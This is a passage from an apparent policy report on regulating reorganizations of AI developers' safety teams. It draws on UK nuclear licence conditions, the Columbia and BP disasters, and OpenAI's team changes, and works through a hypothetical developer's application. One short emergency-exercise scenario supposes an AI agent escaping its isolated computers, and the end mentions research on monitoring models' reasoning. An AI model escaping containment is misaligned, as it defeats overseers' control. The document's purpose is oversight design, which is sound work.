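The better starting point for AI is probably the test of broken promises, combined with minimum contents for the baseline and a stricter exemption for reorganizations. Under a hypothetical version, a developer could reorganize without approval if the staff responsible for each safety function kept all of the following:

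- a reporting line separate from the managers whose work they check
- their decision rights
- the protected number of posts, along with the computing resources and access in the baseline

The developer would notify the regulator before the change rather than in a later update, because it has an interest in judging its own staff independent enough. These conditions would close the gap in the American exemption, so a developer could no longer halve a team or its computing time and call that a reorganization.

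The regulator would still receive some applications for harmless changes. If Ashdown replaced four of its 18 testers with software that ran the same tests better, it would fall below its protected number of 15 and have to apply.

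## Sorting changes by safety significance: the UK nuclear licence condition

Under the American test, a change either needs approval or doesn't. Ashdown's plan to replace four testers with software would therefore go through the same approval process as a plan to dissolve its monitoring team. British nuclear operators grade each change by the harm it could do, and only the most serious changes always need the regulator's agreement before they go ahead.

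### The six paragraphs of Licence Condition 36

ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, which adds that the government has accepted proposals to change how licences are granted and by whom. In summary, Condition 36 has these provisions:

1. The licensee must have enough money and people to run the site safely.
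2. It must make and follow adequate arrangements for controlling any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety.
3. ONR may specify parts of those arrangements that the licensee has to submit for approval.
4. The licensee can't alter an approved part unless ONR approves the alteration.
5. The arrangements must classify changes by their safety significance and require documents that justify each one. Where appropriate, those documents go to ONR.
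6. If ONR directs the licensee to halt a change, the licensee must stop and can't restart without ONR's consent.

The "arrangements" are the licensee's written procedure for planning, checking and carrying out reorganizations. ONR can therefore concentrate on the procedure and examine only some individual changes. A licensee that followed every step but ended up with too few people would still breach the condition's first paragraph. Inspectors don't routinely examine a licensee's finances, but ONR tells them to watch for indirect signs of financial strain, such as persistent staff shortages and late maintenance.

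The sixth paragraph lets ONR halt a change but contains nothing about reversing it. If a company had already moved half a team when the order arrived, those people could stay in their new jobs unless ONR showed that the site no longer had adequate staff.

Condition 36 applies to the whole company, including its head office and board. A licensee must also consider decisions by its parent company that could affect its ability to manage safety. Under a similar AI licence, Google DeepMind would have to assess the effect on its safety work if its parent, Alphabet, cut its supply of chips.

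### Staff cuts at Dounreay and British Energy

The condition dates from a time when British nuclear operators were cutting staff and handing work to contractors. In May 1998 regulators began an audit of Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland run by the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, lists "the effects of contractorisation" first among the audit's subjects. That September the auditors concluded that four years of organizational changes had weakened the site's management and technical resources. Business Insurance's *Dounreay safety deficient* (1998) reports that the site had lost experienced staff, become too dependent on contractors and blurred responsibilities for health and safety. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Authority accepted the need for a "culture change" but stressed that the auditors had found the site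 safe at present.

The next audit, of British Energy, examined reorganization more closely. The government had privatized the newer nuclear power stations in 1996 under British Energy, a holding company whose two subsidiaries held the site licences. Both subsidiaries soon began cutting staff. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, inspected their procedures for managing the cuts in 1997 and early 1998. It found the procedures generally acceptable but questioned their use on teams that were already depleted.

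British Energy then proposed to merge the subsidiaries' central technical teams on 1 January 1999. The Inspectorate agreed to a merger at board level and in some functions that didn't affect safety, but withheld agreement on the rest until it had audited both companies. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American group opposed to nuclear power, later gave the NRC the audit report as evidence in a dispute over transferring a reactor's licence to a company that British Energy half owned.

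The auditors interviewed more than 250 people and found that both companies had planned their cuts on the assumption that there would be less work. At the larger company the work hadn't decreased, so the company filled the gap with contractors, including some of the employees it had just let go. Supervising the contractors took up more of the remaining employees' time. In several key areas the company depended on a single expert. Staff at both companies worked a lot of overtime and didn't report all of it.

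Both companies had a procedure that should have prevented this, but managers weakened it in practice. A manager who had promised a trained replacement before someone left could change this to a promise to "provide training", with no deadline. Some managers signed the justification after the person had gone. The Inspectorate judged that the stations were not in immediate danger, but required both companies to stop the cuts while they dealt with its findings. It published the audit in January 2000 with 103 recommendations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure*.

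Nuclear licences had 35 conditions at the time of the audit. According to a footnote in the report, a thirty-sixth was added after the audit but before the report was published. The footnote doesn't give the reason, but the new condition closely fits what the auditors had found. It also gave the regulator an explicit power to halt a reorganization. The regulator had previously stopped British Energy's cuts without a condition written for that purpose.

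### The four categories

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Managing and Regulating Organisational Change in Nuclear Installations* (2004) advises regulators against reviewing every reorganization, because the reviews would take a lot of time, produce little and interfere with the company's management. Its main author, the British inspector Craig Reiersen, appears to have served on the British Energy audit team. Operators already grade modifications to the plant by their importance to safety, and the paper recommends treating reorganizations the same way.

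ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), a guide for inspectors, describes four categories. Licensees can adapt them, so the examples below are illustrative.

| Category | What could happen if the change went wrong | Nuclear examples | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A major reduction in safety, with possible effects beyond the site | Sale of a licensee; large-scale outsourcing of a safety function | The change waits for ONR's formal agreement |
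| 2 | A significant reduction in safety across much of a site | Large cut to a safety team; new shift patterns | The licensee submits it at least 20 working days ahead, and it waits for agreement if ONR asks to review it |
| 3 | A minor reduction in safety in one plant or department | Small cut to a team; transfer of duties between departments | The licensee enters it in a register that inspectors can sample |
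| 4 | Little or no effect | Staff leaving at the end of a project | The same register |

Category 1 changes need prior approval, and Category 2 changes need notice and a waiting period of 20 working days. That is about four weeks, less than half of the American 60 days. If ONR doesn't want to review a Category 2 change, it should tell the licensee in writing, and the licensee may then go ahead early. But once ONR asks for a review, there is no date on which its silence counts as acceptance, unlike in the United States.

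ONR can also call in a Category 3 or 4 change, which then has to wait for its agreement. This power matters because licensees grade their own changes and have an interest in a low grade. ONR expects someone qualified to challenge each grade independently, and a borderline change should go into the higher category. Public attention doesn't affect the grade, although a licensee may volunteer for closer scrutiny.

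A like-for-like replacement usually needs no grade, but a long vacancy can need one. The Safety Directors Forum notes that ONR treats an absence of more than four weeks as long-term. If an AI licence had a similar rule, a developer whose head of safety resigned could appoint an interim head at once, but would have to assess the arrangement if it lasted more than four weeks.

British licensees are no better able than the NRC to calculate how a reorganization affects safety, so they grade changes by judgement. A wrong grade probably does less damage in the British system, because the grade determines only how closely people examine the change. If a licensee wrongly puts a change in Category 3, it must still record the change in a register, where an inspector may find it.

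### Grading before safeguards count

A licensee has to grade a change as if it had planned or carried out the change badly, and it can't count the safeguards it intends to add. Suppose Ashdown wants an outside firm to take over all of its biological testing, and promises to train two employees to check the firm's results. The change might look minor if the promise counted, but without the training Ashdown might have nobody who could tell whether the tests were any good, so the change belongs in a high category.

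If safeguards lowered the grade, a company could promise good ones and avoid the review where they would be checked. British Energy's managers showed how easily such a promise can weaken after the decision.

The licensee must also consider the transition. A new monitoring team might eventually work better than the old one, but for three weeks during the handover each team might assume that the other was reading the alerts.

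This method puts a careful company in the same category as a careless one proposing the same change, which is unfair to the careful company and slows it down. But ONR considers the safeguards later, when it decides whether the change may proceed. A company with a convincing plan should get agreement faster, especially if it discusses the plan with ONR early. ONR wants those talks to start before the legal consultation period for redundancies.

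### Powers in the licence and powers by agreement

Licence Condition 36 gives ONR power to approve the company's arrangements and any amendment to them, to halt a change, and to consent to a restart. ONR calls these primary powers. The duty to get ONR's agreement to a particular Category 1 reorganization comes from the licensee's own arrangements, not the licence. Those arrangements grant ONR "derived powers", which the guide says have "no formal legal basis" and are administrative arrangements between the two sides. A licensee's arrangements can be adequate without derived powers, although ONR expects licensees to hold back Category 1 changes.

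Derived powers probably still have some indirect legal force. The second paragraph of the condition requires a licensee to follow its arrangements, so a company that ignored its own rule about waiting would arguably breach the licence. Breaching the licence is a criminal offence. If ONR has approved the part of the arrangements that contains the rule, the company can't remove the rule without ONR's permission. ONR could also halt the change.

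This arrangement suits an industry in which a few operators have dealt with the same regulator for decades, but it would be riskier for AI. A regulator can't halt a change that is already complete, and OpenAI's seven Mission Alignment staff had already changed jobs when the press reported that their team had closed. A developer might also challenge a power that the regulator held only by agreement. It would be safer for the AI licence itself to require developers to wait for approval of the most serious changes, and to leave the finer grading to each company's procedure.

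There is little evidence of how often ONR uses its strongest powers. It expects "relatively few" changes to fall into the top category and expects to use its power to halt a change "rarely", but its guide gives no figures for either. Rare use could mean that licensees fix problems early because they know ONR can stop them from going ahead, or that ONR is reluctant to intervene. The number of proposals that licensees amended or withdrew after talking to ONR would help distinguish these explanations.

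ONR's inspections give a better idea of its ordinary work. ONR's *Dounreay inspection ID 53382* (2024) describes a visit to check whether a reorganization called "Fit For the Future", which had recently begun, was affecting safety. The inspectors gave no rating. ONR's *Hinkley Point B inspection ID 53806* (2026) rates the station green and finds that it handles proposed changes adequately as it prepares for dismantling. The inspectors also praised its tool for tracking the actions each change required.

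The industry is less positive about its own compliance. The Safety Directors Forum admitted in 2025 that licensees still complete many assessments retrospectively, because senior managers don't understand the process or their part in it. The British Energy auditors found the same fault in 1999. Managers at AI developers, who are used to moving people within days, would probably also assess changes retrospectively at first. ONR expects a new nuclear company to run its procedure for about 12 months before the licensing decision, and a similar trial period could help AI developers.

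### Splitting a large change into small ones

Any grading system gives companies a reason to split a large change into small ones that each get a low grade. Inspectors call this "salami slicing". Neither ONR nor the industry sets a percentage at which a cut becomes significant, but a hypothetical threshold can illustrate how splitting works.

Suppose an AI licence puts a cut of 15 percent or more of a developer's protected safety posts in Category 2, and a smaller cut in Category 3. A developer with 60 protected posts wants to remove 24 of them, which is 40 percent. It removes six every three months and calculates each cut as a percentage of the protected posts it has at the time.

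| Cut | Posts before | Posts after | Share of current posts | Total cut in 12 months, as a share of the original 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 54 | 10% | 10% |
| April | 54 | 48 | 11.1% | 20% |
| July | 48 | 42 | 12.5% | 30% |
| October | 42 | 36 | 14.3% | 40% |

None of the four cuts reaches 15 percent of current posts, so the developer never has to notify the regulator. The last column shows a rolling total of all cuts in the past 12 months, as a share of the posts at the start of that period. This total passes 15 percent in April, when the developer has removed 12 of its 60 posts. The developer would then have to justify the whole reduction from 60 to 48, not only the latest six posts.

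A rolling period works better than a calendar year, because under a calendar year a cut in December and another in January would be counted separately. But a company could still keep its cuts from being added together by removing six posts every 13 months. Any 12-month period would then contain at most one cut, and the percentages would again be 10, 11.1, 12.5 and 14.3. The regulator could therefore keep a second total, with no time limit, that starts from the last staffing level it reviewed. That total would reach 20 percent at the second cut.

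Percentages don't help when the parts of a change differ in kind. A developer might move its testers under the head of research in March, take away their power to delay a release in June and cut their computing time in September. Someone has to read the three entries together to notice that they concern the same team. ONR tells its inspectors to look through the register for linked changes. This would be easier if an AI developer's register listed changes by safety function.

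Companies also have good reasons to divide a change, since moving one team at a time lets them correct mistakes before they move the next. ONR accepts this if the licensee first writes an overarching proposal that describes the whole change and its combined risks. The proposal doesn't authorize anything by itself. Each stage has its own grade, which must account for the combined risk. If the licensee has graded the overall plan, it must justify giving any stage a lower grade.

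Small changes can also add up without anyone intending it, because different managers make them for unrelated reasons. The industry's guide therefore recommends that a safety committee periodically review all recent changes together.

### Draft categories for an AI developer

A hypothetical AI licence could adapt the British categories as follows. The 15 percent threshold applies to each safety function and uses both running totals.

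| Category | What could happen if the change went wrong | Two examples | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer could fail to prevent or notice severe harm | Dissolving the monitoring team while AI agents keep running; ending the head of safety's power to delay a release | Prior approval, written into the licence |
| 2 | A safety function could become much weaker or lose its independence | Moving testers under the manager whose models they test; cutting a function's protected posts by 15 percent or more | Notice 20 working days ahead; the change waits for agreement if the regulator asks to review it |
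| 3 | A safety function could become slightly weaker | Cutting one of 15 protected testing posts; moving one product's filters from the safeguards team to another safety team | Entry in a register before the change; the regulator may call it in |
| 4 | Little or no effect | Renaming a safety team; returning engineers borrowed for one model's tests to their usual jobs | Entry in the same register; the regulator may call it in |

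OpenAI's merger of July 2026 would fall into at least Category 2, because it put people who assess models under an executive also responsible for research. The merger also affected all of the company's safety teams, and ONR lists changes that involve more than one division under Category 1. Since a borderline change goes into the higher category, OpenAI would probably have had to wait for approval.

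Under this kind of licence condition, the dispute over whether the Preparedness team still existed would have mattered less. Removing the team's separate head, or giving that job to someone who already has another, transfers an important responsibility, so the change would probably fall in Category 2 whether or not a team remained.

The end of the Superalignment team is harder to grade because any harm would take years to appear. British licensees have to consider delayed harm too, so under the same rule OpenAI couldn't have put the change in Category 4 just because its current models were unaffected. Category 1 or 2 would be reasonable if the research had largely stopped, but Category 3 might be enough if it had continued elsewhere with the same people and computing power.

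Ashdown's plan to replace four of its 18 testers with software would leave it with 14, one below its protected number of 15, a shortfall of 6.7 percent. Because the software is a planned safeguard, Ashdown has to grade the change as if the software failed. At 80 percent availability, 14 testers can do the work of 11.2 full-time people, while the tests require 12. The gap is small, so the change belongs in Category 3, and Ashdown could record it and proceed unless the regulator called it in. But if the four included the only tester who can design biological tests, Ashdown could lose that ability, and the change would belong in Category 2 or higher.

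## Preparing and judging an application: a worked example

Suppose Ashdown drops its plan to replace testers with software and, a year later, proposes a much larger reorganization. It wants to move its 60-person safety group, whose head reports to the chief executive, into the research division. The right to delay a release would pass from the head of safety to the head of research. The group would shrink to 45 people, and its share of the company's chip-hours would fall from 10 percent to 6 percent. Both computing figures are higher than in the specimen baseline because newer models take more computing to test. The protected share has also risen, from 4 percent to 8 percent.

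The plan falls in Category 1 because it removes the head of safety's right to delay a release, so Ashdown has to wait for approval. The plan would also need approval under a test based on broken commitments, because all four changes break commitments in Ashdown's baseline.

British guidance for other hazardous industries offers a model for the application. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a reason for the change, a risk assessment and an implementation plan, with more detail for more serious changes. *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, a 2003 guide from the Health and Safety Executive, gives similar advice to chemical plants, oil and gas installations and railways.

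### The reason for the change

In its first draft, Ashdown gives one reason for the whole plan. It wants to go from four major releases a year to six, and thinks safety work will keep up better as part of research. That might justify seating testers beside the people who train the models, but it doesn't explain why the group needs 15 fewer people or why the head of research should decide on delays. Ashdown should give a separate reason for each part of the plan. If it is cutting posts to save money, it should say so, since cost reduction is the first item on ONR's list of common reasons for reorganizing.

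The regulator also needs an objective it can check later. In its second draft, Ashdown promises that testers will join each project 16 weeks before the release decision, instead of eight.

For larger changes, ONR wants licensees to consider other ways of reaching the same objective. Ashdown could lend eight testers to the research teams while the head of safety remained their manager. Ashdown needs to explain why that wouldn't be enough.

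### Who takes each function

HSE recommends "mapping" every task from the old organization to the new one, including duties outside a person's main job. Ashdown starts with a summary.

| Function | Current staff | Protected posts | Proposed posts | Proposed manager, all in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | 18 | 15 | 13 | Head of model evaluation |
| Alignment research | 16 | 12 | 12 | Head of alignment |
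| Safeguards | 12 | 10 | 9 | Head of model engineering |
| Monitoring | 10 | 8 | 8 | Head of research computing |
| Release advice | 4 | 3 | 3 | Head of safety, under the head of research |
| Total | 60 | 48 | 45 | |

When Ashdown maps individual tasks, it finds that two have no owner, even though every function in the summary has a manager. Nobody has taken over the monitoring lead's power to suspend an internal test, and the analysts' new manager is responsible for keeping those tests running. Nobody will check the outside firm's tests either, because two of the three employees who can do it are leaving and the third is moving to other work.

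Some work doesn't appear in any job description. For example, engineers who notice an AI agent behaving strangely may all message the same analyst because she knows the logs well and answers quickly. HSE warns that companies can lose such informal knowledge and relationships unless they make an effort to record them.

### Workload

In 1992, fires killed five employees at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, England, while workers were cleaning a vessel that contained unstable sludge. According to HSE, inexperienced team leaders had organized the cleaning under an overworked area manager after a recent reorganization. Each task was assigned to someone, but nobody had made sure that those people had time to do the work.

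Ashdown's first draft doesn't calculate workload. Ashdown's tests require the full-time work of 12 people at four releases a year. At 80 percent availability, the 13 testers who would remain can do the work of 10.4 people, so the team would fall short even at the current pace. Ashdown justifies the merger by its plan to move to six releases a year, which would require 18 people if the work grew in proportion. The 13 testers could manage that only if each test took about 42 percent less work. Even the current 18 testers can do the work of only 14.4 people, so the faster pace is a reason not to cut testers.

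Ashdown expects the company's total computing to grow by half. With 6 percent of that larger total, the safety group would have 10 percent less computing than it has now, and 40 percent less for each release. That could still be a lot of computing, as Ashdown points out, but the total would have to grow by two-thirds for 6 percent to match what the group has now.

### Risks during the transition

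HSE tells companies to assess the risks of the new organization separately from the risks of the transition. Workload usually rises during the transition, even when the aim is to employ fewer people, because staff have to train each other and write new procedures while doing their normal jobs.

Before NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, it correctly predicted a transition risk but didn't control it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the shuttle program was moving some of Boeing's engineering work from California to Houston. In October 2002 the program warned that the move would increase the risk to missions through the end of 2003 because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. NASA and its main contractor wrote a transition plan but didn't fully carry it out, and the new engineers' training was uneven.

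In January 2003, insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia during launch. For the first time, the Houston engineers analysed damage without guidance from California. They used a model designed for debris about 400 times smaller, and nobody asked their more experienced colleagues for help. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

Ashdown's first draft relies on a similar promise. One of the two specialists who design its biological tests is leaving, and the company plans to train a replacement in the three months after the move. During those months, Ashdown would have nobody to design the tests if the remaining specialist fell ill. ONR expects a licensee to finish such "enabling actions" before the part of the change that depends on them, and to have someone qualified confirm that they are finished. Ashdown should therefore train the replacement before the move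 and keep the departing specialist until the replacement has designed a full set of tests that an independent expert accepts.

### Staff consultation and independent challenge

Managers can't map tasks accurately without help from the people who do them. ONR thinks that in many cases a licensee is unlikely to produce an adequate assessment without actively consulting the affected staff. HSE also wants staff to take part in the decisions.

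Ashdown's staff won't be neutral, though. Someone who expects to lose their job may exaggerate the danger, and someone who is about to work for the head of research may keep quiet. Ashdown could reduce both problems by asking for facts that others can check, such as which tasks each person does, how many hours those tasks take, and which ones nobody else can do. It would include the staff's objections and its replies in the application. Staff should also be able to write to the regulator in confidence.

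Managers can lose objectivity as well, because they like the plan or are under pressure to save money, so HSE recommends a review by independent experts. A committee of Ashdown's board should choose the reviewer, since the head of research gains the most from the plan.

The reviewer would also run a staged emergency. In the scenario, an AI agent escapes its isolated computers at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, two days before a release. The analyst on duty sees the alert and calls the head of research computing, who wants the test to finish. Neither knows whether the analyst can overrule the head. The exercise would help the company's directors understand why the missing owner on the task list is a problem.

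### The implementation plan and a way back

In its second draft, Ashdown divides the change into stages separated by hold points, where it must stop until someone outside the research division confirms that it has met the conditions for continuing. The company moves the teams first and cuts posts last, because it can restore a reporting line in a day but might need months to replace a specialist.

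ONR suggests that where the consequences could be serious, a licensee should remain able to reverse the change for a suitable period. Ashdown would keep all 60 people and their computing allocation for six months. Keeping the 15 extra people would cost 7.5 person-years of salary, but Ashdown would still have the people it needed if the merger failed.

Both British regulators prefer early-warning indicators, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, to counts of accidents. HSE advises companies to start measuring before the change, because otherwise they have nothing to compare the later figures with. Ashdown's indicators might look like this:

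| Indicator | Before the move | Stop before the next stage if |
|---|---|---|
| Time between test results and release decision | 12 days | Any release has fewer than 10 days |
| Planned tests completed | 40 of 40 | Testers omit any test without the reviewer's agreement |
| Serious alerts open for more than 24 hours | One a month | There are more than three in a month |
| Overtime per safety employee | Three hours a week | The average exceeds six hours for four weeks |
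| Safety requests for chips that research delays or refuses | 5% | The share exceeds 10% |

Ashdown should also record formal objections to releases, but without a threshold. Objections might fall from six a year to one because testers now fix problems earlier, or because they're afraid to object. The regulator would have to interview the testers to find out which.

### Embedded or separate safety teams

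According to The Next Web, Mark Chen justified OpenAI's July 2026 merger by saying that embedded safety staff have a say from the start, rather than only at a final check before launch. This is plausible, because a tester who sees the training plan can ask the researchers to leave out a dangerous set of biology papers, which might take an afternoon. Once the model has been trained, the company might have to retrain it or rely on filters. Safety staff who work beside the researchers also understand the models better and hear about odd results that nobody writes up.

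The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's findings give some support to this view, because they show that a safety group can be too far from the work to be useful. The Board found that system safety engineering at NASA was separate from mainstream engineering and wasn't vigorous enough to influence the shuttle's design.

But the investigators were more concerned about dependence. Shuttle managers paid for the safety staff who oversaw them, so the program's budget affected how much oversight it received. One safety manager held four roles for different parts of NASA and had to independently assess his own activities. Kennedy Space Center had put its safety staff inside the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight, much as Ashdown proposes to put its safety staff inside research. The investigators concluded that this weakened oversight and that quality inspectors could become too familiar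 with the programs they checked.

During Columbia's last flight, safety staff were largely silent in the key meetings. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the images that could have shown it.

Schedule pressure can influence people who are acting in good faith. According to Government Executive's *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (2003), Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation, called schedules "good management tools" but was concerned that parts of NASA denied being under any pressure. Ashdown's head of research would be responsible both for meeting a release date and for deciding whether to miss it. An honest person in that position might want stronger evidence of danger two days before a launch than two months before it.

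The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only that authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. Ashdown's plan would do nearly the opposite by putting the safety budget, the release schedule and the power to delay releases under one person.

A separate office isn't enough, though. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, NASA created a headquarters safety office, but its head had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere, and local safety staff depended on other programs for money. In 1990 government auditors concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organization. Ashdown's regulator should therefore check whether reporting to the chief executive actually gives the head of safety influence before treating the loss of that reporting line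 as serious.

One disaster can't show how often embedding fails. The investigators knew how the flight had ended, and NASA had many other problems, including budget cuts and databases that few people could use. The investigators also looked at organizations with better records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which separates technical authority from program management, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Air Force rockets, which an independent corporation checks before launch, failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial rockets. But the Air Force and commercial operators may have had different rockets and budgets, so independence might explain only part of the gap.

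Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues more generally in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that campaigns to change attitudes seldom work because an organization's culture comes from its structure. He thinks decentralized structures let profit and production take precedence over safety. Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion* gives an example from BP, where the process safety manager at the Texas City refinery had no reporting link to the company's vice president for health and safety.

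*How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, by Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, explains how reporting lines can affect a single decision. Before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico blowout, BP's engineers worked under local line managers. When an engineer proposed a safer method, the manager could weigh it against cost and production before any senior technical expert had assessed it, so a good proposal could fail without anyone higher up hearing about it.

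Companies often try to compromise by giving safety staff two bosses. According to Monteiro and colleagues, usually only one of them appoints the employee, sets their goals and judges their performance, and that person becomes the real boss. The other reporting line, often dotted on the organization chart, becomes a way to give advice. The same arrangement can favour safety if the safety department controls appointments and appraisals while its staff provide technical services to the business.

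The evidence for this is only suggestive. Monteiro and colleagues did fieldwork in 2016 and 2017 at one oil and gas company with a highly decentralized safety function, so they had no centralized company to compare it with. They accept that decentralized companies can be safe and that centralized ones can be slow to decide. BP's sites were also scattered around the world, while Ashdown's testers might work down the hall from the chief executive. But the influence of a boss who controls pay and appraisals probably doesn't depend much on distance.

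Most of the benefits of embedding come from where people work and what they can see, while the benefits of separation come from who controls their pay, budget and right to object. Ashdown could therefore seat its testers with the researchers and bring them into projects earlier without making the head of research their boss.

### The regulator's questions

The regulator should put the same questions separately to senior managers and to the staff who do the work:

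1. Which reason supports each part of the plan, and what alternatives did Ashdown reject?
2. Who will perform every safety task on the first day, and how many hours will it take?
3. Who appoints the head of safety, sets the goals of the post and decides its pay?
4. If the heads of safety and research disagree about a release, who decides, and does the board hear both sides?
5. What did staff object to, and what did Ashdown change in response?
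6. Which safeguards already work, and who outside research has checked them?
7. What result would make Ashdown stop, and how quickly could it restore the old arrangement?

The regulator can investigate the fourth question by reviewing past disagreements. Suppose the head of safety has delayed two releases in the past two years, against the wishes of the head of research. Testers found a faulty filter during the nine-day delay to one model and nothing during the 14-day delay to the other. Under the proposed structure, both releases would probably have gone ahead on time. Ashdown would have avoided the 14-day delay, but it would have released a model with a faulty filter.

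### A calendar for the application

The periods below are invented, except the one for the final review. HSE advises companies to plan reviews because problems can appear six months to a year after a change.

| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ashdown tells the regulator about the plan, before formal redundancy talks, and starts measuring the indicators |
| 2–5 | Staff map their tasks and comment on the plan |
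| 6–8 | The independent reviewer examines the plan and runs the staged emergency |
| 9 | Ashdown's board endorses the application and submits it |
| 10–14 | The regulator interviews staff and asks for missing evidence |
| 17 | The regulator decides |
| 18–21 | Ashdown completes the training and other enabling actions; the reviewer checks them |
| 22 | The teams move, with no cuts to posts or computing |
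| 48 | After two releases, Ashdown and the regulator review the indicators before any cuts |
| 74 | The reviewer examines the new organization a year after the move |

The regulator takes eight weeks to decide, and its silence doesn't count as approval. If Ashdown delays the move, it should check that its assumptions still hold. ONR expects licensees to do this because other changes may have happened in the meantime.

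The review after a year matters because early results can be misleading. In November 1996, as NASA handed much of its shuttle work to a single contractor, a safety panel concluded that efforts to streamline the program had not created unacceptable risks. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, another team found three years later, after several close calls, that NASA's safety organization wasn't independent enough. Ashdown's testers might likewise keep their old habits for months after the merger and lose them only as new managers replaced the people who had established those habits.

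### Three possible decisions

In its final application, Ashdown gives every task an owner, trains the biological tester before the move and adds the hold points. It still wants 45 posts and 6 percent of the computing, and it still wants the head of research to hold the right to delay.

The regulator could approve this plan in full if Ashdown had already replaced the capacity and independence that the plan would remove. Ashdown would need strong evidence that the smaller group could do the work. For example, new software might have run the tests alongside the human testers for three releases, found the same problems and saved enough work for 13 people to handle six releases a year. Another independent body would also need the power to stop a release. A board committee might be suitable if it had its own technical staff and received the test results directly.

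The regulator would be right to refuse the first draft, because it left two tasks without an owner, didn't assess workload and postponed essential training until after the move. The regulator should give these reasons in writing and explain what would change its decision, so that Ashdown can correct the plan and apply again.

The final application deserves approval with conditions. Ashdown has made a reasonable case for seating safety staff with researchers, but not for cutting the protected posts and computing or for moving the right to delay. The regulator would let the group join the research division on these conditions:

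- The head of safety keeps the right to delay a release for up to 30 days, and only the board can overrule it.
- The head of safety has a direct line to a board committee, which decides on the appointment, pay and dismissal of whoever holds the post.
- The head of safety appraises the testers and monitoring analysts. Research managers may comment but don't decide.
- The monitoring lead keeps the power to suspend an internal test.
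- Ashdown keeps all 60 people and 10 percent of its computing until the review after two releases. It may then go down to 48 posts and 8 percent, but needs new approval to go any lower.
- Ashdown makes no more than four major releases a year until it can show that it has enough testers for six. With 15 testers, software would have to save a third of the work.

These conditions would give Ashdown the early involvement it asked for and, eventually, 12 of the 15 job cuts. They may not fully protect independence, because the head of research would still run the division and could leave the head of safety out of important meetings. The committee therefore has to control the head of safety's appointment and pay. If Ashdown rejected that condition, the regulator should refuse the application.

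Other facts could change the decision. If the head of research earned a bonus for meeting release dates, Ashdown would have to remove it before the move. If several specialists resigned when they heard about the plan, the regulator should delay the move until Ashdown had replaced them, even if every other part of the application was sound. If the records showed that the chief executive had routinely pressed the head of safety to withdraw objections, the regulator would have less reason to preserve Ashdown's current structure. The merger might then improve independence, provided that the board committee took over control of the post from the chief executive.

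## Detecting losses that no application reports, and enforcing the rule

Ashdown told its regulator what it wanted to change. But a safety function can also weaken without a proposed reorganization, when people resign, posts stay empty or chips go to other projects. A regulator that only read applications would miss these losses, and by the time it found out, it might have few ways to repair the damage.

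### How a function weakens under the same organization chart

OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to have been short of computing power well before the company dissolved it in May 2024. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike complained as he left that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about six people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never met the pledge and repeatedly turned down requests for chips. There are no public usage figures to verify this.

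OpenAI's 20 percent pledge covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, although Transformer describes it as a share of the company's total. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 units by then. The team would get 200 of them over four years, or 50 a year. If OpenAI's total use grew from 500 units in the first year to 2,000 in the fourth, the team's share would fall from 10 percent to 2.5 percent, even though OpenAI had kept its promise. The pledge also had no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first ten months and still claimed to be on schedule. A licence would need to set a share for each quarter, as in Ashdown's baseline, and require a record of every request that managers refused.

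People can also leave one at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to 16 in 2024, a loss of about 47 percent within months. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder. The estimate has weaknesses, since Kokotajlo was a critic who had already left, and he gave no figure for new hires. He also said that some who stayed could work on similar projects in other teams. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

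Under the draft categories for an AI licence, a developer must give notice before it cuts 15 percent of a function's protected posts. A resignation leaves the post in place, so OpenAI could have lost 14 of those 30 people without triggering the rule. If the rule also counted empty posts, and protected all 30 posts, the fifth unfilled departure would have triggered it.

A safety team can also join and leave a company between two reviews. In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tested AI systems for weaknesses and built safeguards for them. They were gone about four months later. According to People Matters, Meta's spokesperson said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" and that the company was still committed to work on safety. A regulator that compared Meta's organization in May and November might have seen no difference. It would have needed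 to ask what work the team had taken on between those dates and who was doing that work after the team left.

Filled posts can hide a shortage too. Suppose three of Ashdown's 18 testers resign and the company hires two beginners. The chart shows 17 testers, above the protected number of 15. But the beginners can't design or judge tests yet, and training each one takes a quarter of an experienced colleague's time. That leaves the equivalent of 14.5 experienced testers. At 80 percent availability they can do the work of 11.6 people, but the tests require 12.

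### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, the date given in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

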